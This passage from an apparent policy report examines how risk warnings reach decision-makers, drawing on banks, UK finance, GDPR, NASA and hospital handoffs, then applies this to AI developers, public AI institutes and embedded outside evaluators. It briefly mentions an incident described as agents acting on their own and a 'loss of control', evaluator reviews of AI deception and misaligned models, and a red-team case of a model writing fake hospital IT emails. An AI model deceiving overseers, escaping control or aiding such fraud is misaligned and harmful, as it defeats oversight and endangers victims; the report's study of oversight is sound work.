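There is more data on banks than on technology companies, because many banks had appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis and then suffered very different losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk management, based on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

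*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The usual measures of good corporate governance were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. This is some support for giving a risk owner direct access to the board, although shareholders' returns are a poor guide to harm to other people.

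Neither study shows that the risk officer caused the difference. A cautious board may pay its risk officer well and also avoid bad loans, and it might have avoided them without one. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to allow for this, but these can't fully replace an experiment. The studies also didn't measure communication. A powerful officer may have heard about bad loans earlier than a weak one, or may have heard at the same time and been better able to refuse them.

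Another study of banks, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), found a harmful effect. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin followed more than 150 large US banks over a similar period and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives. They suggest that some risk officers approved of these derivatives because the products could increase shareholder value, and that traders watched their own risks less once somebody else had the job. Some of the ethics staff experienced the second problem with product teams.

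The findings are compatible if the officer's standing matters more than the appointment. Appointing a risk officer may have made traders less careful everywhere, and perhaps only officers with enough seniority, pay and access to the board could make up for it. This explanation is plausible, but the studies weren't designed to test it.

### Named managers in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, goes further than any AI law in naming the people responsible. Each senior manager must have a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm must keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

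The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, published an evaluation in December 2020 in which about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The firms may have answered favourably because the regulator can fine them and because they had spent a good deal of money on the regime. The question also concerned behaviour in general, and a manager may keep better records and attend more meetings without hearing about problems any sooner.

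One of the few penalties shows how a named owner can still lack information. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, the system failed and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was personally responsible for the bank's technology. His duties were in writing and he could be penalized for neglecting them, yet he didn't make sure that the bank got enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023, partly for this failure. A risk owner at an AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on a short memo that says the safeguards work.

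In July 2025, the government and regulators proposed reforms meant to roughly halve the regime's burden on firms. The reforms would give firms more time to replace a senior manager who leaves unexpectedly and simplify the certification of less senior staff, but would keep senior managers individually responsible. This suggests that policymakers think the paperwork had grown too heavy but that naming people is still worthwhile, though it doesn't show what effect naming them has.

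### Data protection officers in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The organisation must involve the officer in good time in every matter concerning personal data. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and may not hold a second post that creates a conflict of interest. The officer advises and monitors but has no power to stop a project.

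The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published the results of a joint investigation of these officers in January 2024. Twenty-five authorities collected more than 17,000 responses. Most of the answers were encouraging, but regulators repeatedly found officers who had too few resources, had conflicting duties or didn't report regularly to top management. The sample is very large for this subject, but the organisations and officers were describing themselves, and there was no comparison group of similar organisations without an officer.

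The most useful lesson for an AI developer is probably that a legal right to be consulted doesn't guarantee regular contact with decision-makers. The law gives data protection officers more independence than Anthropic's published policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions. Nobody seems to have compared how reliably the two arrangements bring bad news to senior leaders.

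### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA is the clearest case of an organisation that created technical owners with authority because warnings had failed. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Engineers asked through several informal routes for military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing, so they could see how badly it was damaged. The manager who chaired the mission team tried to find out who required the images, found no formal requirement and let the matter drop. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

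The engineers had noticed the danger, and some had spoken up. But none had the authority to order the pictures, and the managers who did were also responsible for the schedule. The accident investigation board therefore recommended an independent technical authority with control over technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board wanted to avoid a conflict of interest like the one that later arose when Boeing employees helped certify the company's own aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

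NASA gave its chief engineer this authority, and he delegated parts of it to named engineers, each responsible for a particular system or discipline. In 2006 the agency began routing the authority through the engineering organisations at its centres. It kept the authority separate from programme managers and added formal procedures for dissent.

Under the new structure, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded objections to the July 2006 shuttle launch because foam could still come off one part of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. Neither man appealed, since the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The flight ended safely. Griffin knew of the objections when he made the decision and had to answer them openly, whereas in 2003 the engineers' concern had been lost among informal emails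 and meetings.

This is good evidence that named people with authority can get a warning to the top, but it is one case, three years after a disaster that everyone in the room remembered. The safety record can't add much. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, after two losses in its first 113. If the danger had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been:

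(111/113)^22 ≈ 0.68

Even if none of the reforms had worked, NASA would have had about a two in three chance of the same record. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, which makes it even harder to credit the technical authority for that record.

### Fixing the form of the message

Columbia's managers had received part of the engineers' analysis in a set of slides. One slide gave the impression that the available test data erred on the side of caution. The foam that hit the wing was about 640 times the volume of the pieces used in the tests, but this appeared in the slide's last lines. The investigation board thought a senior manager could easily have read this slide without realising that lives were at risk. An owner with full authority might also have missed the danger.

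Hospitals have tested changing what staff tell each other without changing who is responsible. When a doctor finishes a shift, she briefs the next doctor on each patient, and mistakes in this handoff can be dangerous. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) tested a fixed format called I-PASS with junior doctors at nine children's hospitals. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The programme also included training, observation with feedback, and a campaign to make the format routine.

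Researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harms per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harms nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes spent on each patient in the spoken handover | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harms by 30%, while the small change in unpreventable harms could easily have been due to chance. That pattern makes it less likely that the hospitals had simply admitted healthier patients. The researchers also found that both written and spoken handovers included the important information more often. The bank studies did not measure the content of messages in this way.

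The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group, so other improvements could have contributed to the fall in errors. The training and the attention may also have mattered as much as the format. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

The larger doubt is whether the hospital handover format applies to an AI developer. A hospital patient already has a responsible doctor, and the doctor who is leaving knows who needs the information. An analyst who notices a suspicious customer may not know whom to tell, and a good form is of little use if nobody has to read it. Both doctors in a handover also want the patient to recover, while a tester and a product manager may want different things from a launch. The format could therefore help most in companies that already have a named owner, rather than as a substitute for one.

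### Naming, power and form compared

The evidence is strongest for standardizing the form of the message, weaker for giving the owner power, and weakest for naming an owner without doing either. The table lists the studies and cases from strongest to weakest evidence.

| Evidence | What changed or varied | What researchers or regulators measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-PASS | Form of the message, with training | Content of handovers, errors and harm | No parallel control group; hospitals |
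| Bank risk officers | Officer's standing and reporting line | Losses and returns | Nothing on communication; careful banks may differ in other ways |
| NASA | Named engineers with independent authority | Nothing systematic; one well-documented dispute | A single organisation after a disaster |
| Interviews by Rakova and colleagues, Ali and colleagues and Lee and colleagues | Roles and authority differed between workplaces | Staff's descriptions of how concerns travel | Small samples, no comparison of results |
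| UK senior managers | Named people with personal liability | Firms' opinions of behaviour | Firms answering their regulator |
| EU data protection officers | Named people with protection but no veto | Self-reported independence and resources | No comparison group |
| OpenAI disputes | Nothing that isolates an owner | Competing accounts | Few sources, facts in dispute |

There is hardly any evidence on the effect of naming an owner by itself, because organisations seldom make that change without others. British senior managers also face fines, EU data protection officers also have legal protection, and NASA's engineers also controlled technical requirements. The interviews show that people waste time and drop problems when they don't know who is responsible, so naming somebody should at least save them the search. But the presence of risk officers coincided with more derivatives, which is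 a reason to expect a drawback as well.

The case for giving the owner power is stronger because quite different kinds of evidence support it. Banks did better when risk officers had high standing or reported to the board, NASA's technical authorities brought an objection to the administrator, and ethics staff who lacked authority had to rely on charm and personal contacts. This evidence doesn't show how much power is enough, or whether people tell a powerful owner more or such an owner just does more with the same information.

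### A test that a developer could run

A developer could run an experiment on the hundreds of smaller decisions it makes about features, filters and customers' access, by varying how warnings reach the people who make them. It couldn't do this with launches of its largest models, because there are only a few each year and a mistake could be disastrous.

Suppose a company's internal auditor randomly assigns its 24 product teams to three groups of eight for a year. The first group carries on as before. Each team in the second gets a named misuse risk owner with no new powers. Each team in the third gets a named owner who may also hold a feature for up to five days and demand test results within two days. In every group, four teams write up findings however they like, and the other four use a one-page form modelled on I-PASS. The form covers the severity, the evidence, the main caveat, the action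 needed and what would make things worse. The recipient must repeat the finding back in their own words. This design can separate the effects of naming an owner, giving the owner powers and using the form. It can also show whether the form works better when there is an owner to receive it.

The main difficulty is that nobody can count real warnings that staff never raised. The auditor could avoid this problem by planting findings, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A planted finding might be a log of a tester getting the model to write emails posing as a hospital's IT department, or a made-up account that does the same. The auditor would know who saw each finding and which five facts the decision-maker needs.

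| Measure | How the auditor would collect it |
|---|---|
| Planted findings that reach the decision-maker within five working days | Dates in messages and meeting records |
| Facts that survive, out of five | A reader who doesn't know the team's group checks the final memo |
| Understanding | The decision-maker rates the severity, and the auditor compares this with the tester's rating |
| Willingness to speak up | Anonymous survey every three months, asking whether staff expect a report to change anything |
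| Cost | Hours spent on reports, days of delay, and holds that an independent panel considers unnecessary |

The auditor should also vary how many people see each planted finding. If an owner helps mainly by stopping people from waiting for each other to report, the benefit should be larger when five people have seen the problem than when one has. And if the owner's power encourages people to report, teams whose owner can hold a feature should pass on more findings even in months when the owner doesn't hold any.

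A rough calculation shows that the test is feasible. Suppose 60% of planted findings reach the decision-maker in time under current practice, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%. With independent findings, the standard formula gives:

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78 findings in each group

(The 7.84 comes from the usual standards for statistical significance and power.) Findings from the same team aren't independent, because some teams are simply better at passing things on. If each team gets 20 planted findings and the correlation within teams is a modest 0.05, the requirement almost doubles:

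78 × (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 153 findings in each group

Eight teams with 20 findings each, or fewer than two a month per team, would provide 160 findings. That is only just enough, and the small number of teams reduces the margin further. It would be too few to reliably detect a smaller effect. For example, if naming an owner raised the share to 80% and the extra powers raised it only to 90%, the company would need more than twice as many findings in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the second increase. Two or three developers could run the same test and combine their results.

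Staff should know beforehand that some findings will be planted, though not which, so nobody feels tricked later. A few people in the audit team would have to watch every planted finding and reveal it before it delayed a real launch or led anyone to contact the police. For referral decisions, the company could use old cases with identifying details removed. An outside assessor should hold the list of measures from the start and have the right to publish the results, since a company that found its new risk owners made no difference might be tempted to hide this.

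## How developers' incentives differ from those of public agencies

A developer that misses a dangerous use of its model usually bears only part of the resulting harm, but it bears most of the losses from a delayed launch. Public agencies have no products to launch, but they depend on ministers, budgets and, in the case of AI, the goodwill of the companies whose models they test.

### What pulls a developer away from looking

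In the invented example of gangs that extort money from hospitals, a new model led to 2.2 extra successful attacks a year. Suppose each attack costs the hospital and its patients $10 million, and three more weeks of red-teaming would let the developer prevent half of the extra attacks. The delay would cost the developer $6 million in profit.

harm prevented = 2.2 × $10 million ÷ 2 = $11 million

The extra testing prevents $11 million in harm and costs the developer $6 million, so it is worth the money if one counts everybody's losses. But if lawsuits and lost customers make the developer pay for only a tenth of the harm, testing saves the company just $1.1 million. The developer would have to bear about 55% of the harm (6 ÷ 11) for the delay to pay for itself. This calculation leaves out customers' losses from waiting and rivals' gains from the sales they pick up.

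Looking for misuse also creates a record that plaintiffs can use. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs point to OpenAI reviewers who found the threat credible, evidence that wouldn't exist if the company had never reviewed the account. A court can still find a company negligent for failing to look for a danger it should have expected. But a cautious lawyer may worry more about a damaging memo that already exists than about a hypothetical lawsuit over a failure to look.

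Users also want privacy. Deep Ganguli, who leads a small Anthropic team that studies AI's effects on society, said in Tom's Hardware Italia's *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA* that a company can have a great deal of insight if it gives its users no privacy. His team built Clio, a tool that lets staff see clusters of topics in people's conversations with Claude. Such a tool could reveal a sudden rise in requests for fake hospital emails, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular customer is a criminal.

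### Why rewards for launches reduce safety work

These pressures act on the whole company, but its employees respond to their own rewards. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well.

In a simple version, a team divides its effort between launch work, L, and safety work, S. Each unit of launch work earns it a reward r, such as bonuses and promotion. Each unit of safety work earns s, which is mostly the satisfaction of doing the job properly, because nobody can easily count attacks that didn't happen. Effort is tiring, and the two tasks compete for the same people:

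cost of effort = (L² + S²) ÷ 2 + γ × L × S

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much doing one task makes the other harder. The team keeps adding work of each type until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so that r = L + γS and s = S + γL. Solving these two equations gives:

safety work = (s − γ × r) ÷ (1 − γ²)

A higher reward for launches therefore reduces safety work. The table uses γ = 0.5 and s = 1.

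| Reward for launch work | Launch work | Safety work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The team cares about safety equally in the first and last rows. It does 50% more total work in the last row, so a manager who looked only at output would think the bonus had worked.

Developers could reward safety work as well, but they would need a way to measure it. A bonus for each jailbreak found would probably produce many trivial jailbreaks. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer may do better with weaker rewards for the measurable task, or even a fixed salary. They also give reasons to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which supports the EU Code's separation of risk assessment from research and product development.

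A company can also make safety work a condition of launching. If no model ships until its filters pass a test, a team that wants its launch bonus has to build the filters. Anthropic says its own policy had this effect, and calls the policy a "forcing function". By its account, it developed better classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what Claude answers, to meet the policy's standard for chemical and biological weapons. The method works only as well as the test, because a team under pressure may build filters that pass it but stop few criminals.

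The model can't show how serious the problem is at any particular developer. That would take details of how the company pays and promotes its staff, which developers rarely publish.

### What pulls the other way

Lawsuits make developers pay for more of the harm. Besides the 41 suits over Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faces one from the state of California. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he accused the company of putting growth before safety. His examples seem mostly to concern agents acting on their own, but putting growth before safety would also weaken work on misuse. Lawsuits are slow, however, and work best when a victim can trace the harm to one product. A hospital whose staff were fooled by an AI-written email may never learn which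 model wrote it.

Reputational damage comes faster but has a similar weakness as an incentive, because it follows only from misuse that people hear about. A scandal can also hurt every developer at once, which gives each one a reason to leave expensive prevention to the others.

Large business customers give developers reasons both to strengthen and to limit misuse controls. A bank that builds a service on a model wants to know that criminals can't easily turn it against the bank's clients, and it can press the developer on this before signing a contract. But it also doesn't want the developer's investigators reading its data or an oversensitive filter interrupting its programmers.

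Developers also hope that visible precautions will prevent stricter rules. This can lead them to adopt real safeguards, though it favours those that outsiders can see.

Staff conviction may be the most underrated of these pressures, since skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. The Wall Street Journal described how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed "pacing" the most advanced research, though this doesn't prove that he changed their minds. Commercial secrecy can also outweigh staff conviction. When OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while the researcher Tomek Korbak objected that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed METR a limited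 inquiry and later dismissed Korbak for what it said were other reasons.

### When a competitor goes first

Both companies' safety rules take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted critics who thought the clause would speed up a race to the bottom. The critics' remarks leave out the clause's conditions. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

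Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, contained a similar footnote. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, because the extra risk Anthropic added would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 went further by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reasons were the ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might not be able to build. On the last point, it cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was not currently possible.

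Such provisions follow from measuring a model's marginal risk against its rivals, and they have the same weakness as that method. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, while that rival is taking its customers. If it loosens its rules, other companies can then use their own provisions to do the same. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a useful check because it gives regulators and customers a chance to object before the next company follows.

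### What public agencies have to fear

An agency with a mandate to protect the public should count the harm to hospitals that the developer ignores. In practice, its decisions also depend on the people who set its budget and can rewrite its mission.

Officials have reputations to protect as well. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argued that politicians and officials often work harder to avoid blame than to win credit, partly because the public notices losses more than gains. They may present events favourably, hand a risky task to another body, or adopt rules that are easy to defend afterwards. An agency that tests AI models could avoid blame by following a fixed list of tests and declining to give an overall verdict. Its staff could then defend every step even if the tests had missed the danger.

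Regulators who approve products have a reason to be slow. If they approve a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and legislators hold hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never know that it could have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single congressional inquiry into a failure to approve a new drug. An AI regulator with the power to block releases would probably be too slow for the same reason, and hospitals would wait longer for models that find flaws in their networks.

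Secrecy also keeps agencies and developers from combining what they know. An agency may be unable to share intelligence with a developer whose staff lack security clearance, and the developer may withhold details of its model for fear that a rival will obtain them.

### Two institutes that cannot block a release

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force that had £100 million in initial funding, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers told it to focus on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and to stop working on bias or freedom of speech. The change arguably improved its work on misuse, because it came with a new criminal misuse team run jointly with the interior ministry.

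The institute is not a regulator and depends on developers for access to models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies hadn't given it this access, despite public promises the previous autumn. Access has improved since, but the institute still had too little time to finish its tests of GPT-6 Astra. It publishes testing software, reports on general trends and results for some named models. It doesn't certify any model as safe, which reflects the limits of testing and also leaves it less exposed to blame.

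The American institute has changed direction more sharply. It began in 2023 inside NIST, and Congress gave it $10 million for the 2024 financial year, a tiny amount compared with the developers' own budgets. NIST says more than 70 experts commented on the institute's draft guidelines on misuse. When the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center still tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it was also told to guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. That role could conflict with its testing work, which may require it to publish bad news about those companies.

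What the center publishes depends partly on whose permission it needs. In September 2025 it released a highly critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model weights, so the testers didn't need the company's cooperation. In late 2024 the center and its British counterpart had published tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models under voluntary agreements, which the companies could decline to renew. Testers who depend on such agreements have a reason to phrase unwelcome findings gently, even if nobody asks them to.

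Political direction can change within months. In June 2026, after worries about models' cyber capabilities, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) noted that by late September the White House was endorsing what the president called "self-policing".

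### When company staff do an agency's checks

An agency short of specialists can let a company's employees check the company's work on the agency's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft makers, and Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of how it can go wrong. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

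A panel of international aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's certification work on it. The employees who acted for the FAA still worked for Boeing. A House of Representatives committee report from 2020 cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

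Congress then ordered an expert review, which the FAA published in February 2024. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and some employees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, and the panel thought this had reduced interference. But managers could still punish the unit's members through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off in a downturn.

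Boeing's checkers had written authority from a federal agency, which no risk owner at an AI company has, and the panel still thought that Boeing's control over their pay could affect how they used that authority. A developer that wants an independent risk owner should therefore not let the executives responsible for launches decide the owner's pay or dismissal.

Aviation oversight also has an advantage over AI oversight, because the FAA sets binding standards and can take back the powers it delegates. The British and American AI institutes have no approval power to delegate. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it returned only part of that job.

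The table compares what the people involved lose when an assessment misses a real risk and when it raises a false alarm.

| Who | Cost of a missed risk | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the public | Most of the harm | Useful tools arrive later, usually without anyone noticing |
| Developer | Lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules, but often only part of the harm | Delayed revenue and customers who move to a rival |
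| Risk owner in the company | Blame, especially if the owner approved the release | Strained relationships and less credibility next time |
| Business customers | Attacks on their own clients, and a supplier in trouble | Interrupted work |
| Testing institute without a veto | Embarrassment if it tested the model | Worse access and complaints from ministers |
| Regulator with a veto | Public inquiries and dismissals | Complaints from the developer, but seldom a scandal |
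| Outside evaluator | Damage to its reputation | Possible loss of access |

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have been bringing in outside evaluators to work on their premises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. As of 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

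Ten days later METR got much better terms from Anthropic. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what Anthropic removed.

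SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has less freedom to publish than METR. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. SecureBio is the evaluator most clearly focused on misuse, while METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, as METR lists them, have mostly concerned automated research and misaligned models. Some caution is reasonable because a careless report on weapons could help someone build one, but Anthropic could have required approval only for dangerous details. Anthropic did let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report, and it says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom.

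OpenAI's terms are tighter and vary by evaluator. In a pilot that ended in August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators expected more openness in future.

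In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements that include procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they may interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported similar doubts among researchers. OpenAI's choice of interviewees seems the more serious limit for anyone studying internal communication, because assessors especially need to meet testers whose warnings managers ignored.

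Evaluators with formal publication rights can still feel pressure to keep a developer happy because, like the public institutes, they depend on developers for access. After investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that they made some decisions about drafting and redacting the report partly out of fear of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents.

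Money also creates a conflict in some cases. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will do the work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, noted that an open letter from evaluators had opposed such commercial ties. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access and computing credit. In August, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments.

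Evaluators have nonetheless published criticism that a company would be unlikely to write about itself. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, because a staff survey it relied on offered little evidence. Outside readers got a less complete version of METR's November review of the next report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Both reviews covered AI speeding up AI research, so neither shows how well the arrangement would work for evidence of misuse.

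Anthropic compared its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The physical arrangement is similar, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can presumably end the relationship, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document is voluntary and, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

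The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and give an internal team the authority to make sure the monitoring works and to fix problems. An independent outsider will assess the same controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from both the team and the outsider and be responsible for making sure the company corrects any faults.

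This resembles the three lines model, and the outside evaluator's direct access to the board is a strength. The second layer nearly gives a team documented authority, but the accord doesn't specify the team's powers or provide for a named risk owner.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the government has appointed no common auditor, that there is no single testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The companies know the technology best, but they also share an interest in standards that none of them finds expensive. A public agency at those meetings could at least represent hospitals.

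A weak shared promise can also displace a company's stronger individual one. OpenAI presented its November assessments as part of meeting the accord and, as thezvi observed, didn't mention Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The accord might still gain some legal force if a large developer copies the four layers into its safety framework, which California can enforce under SB 53.
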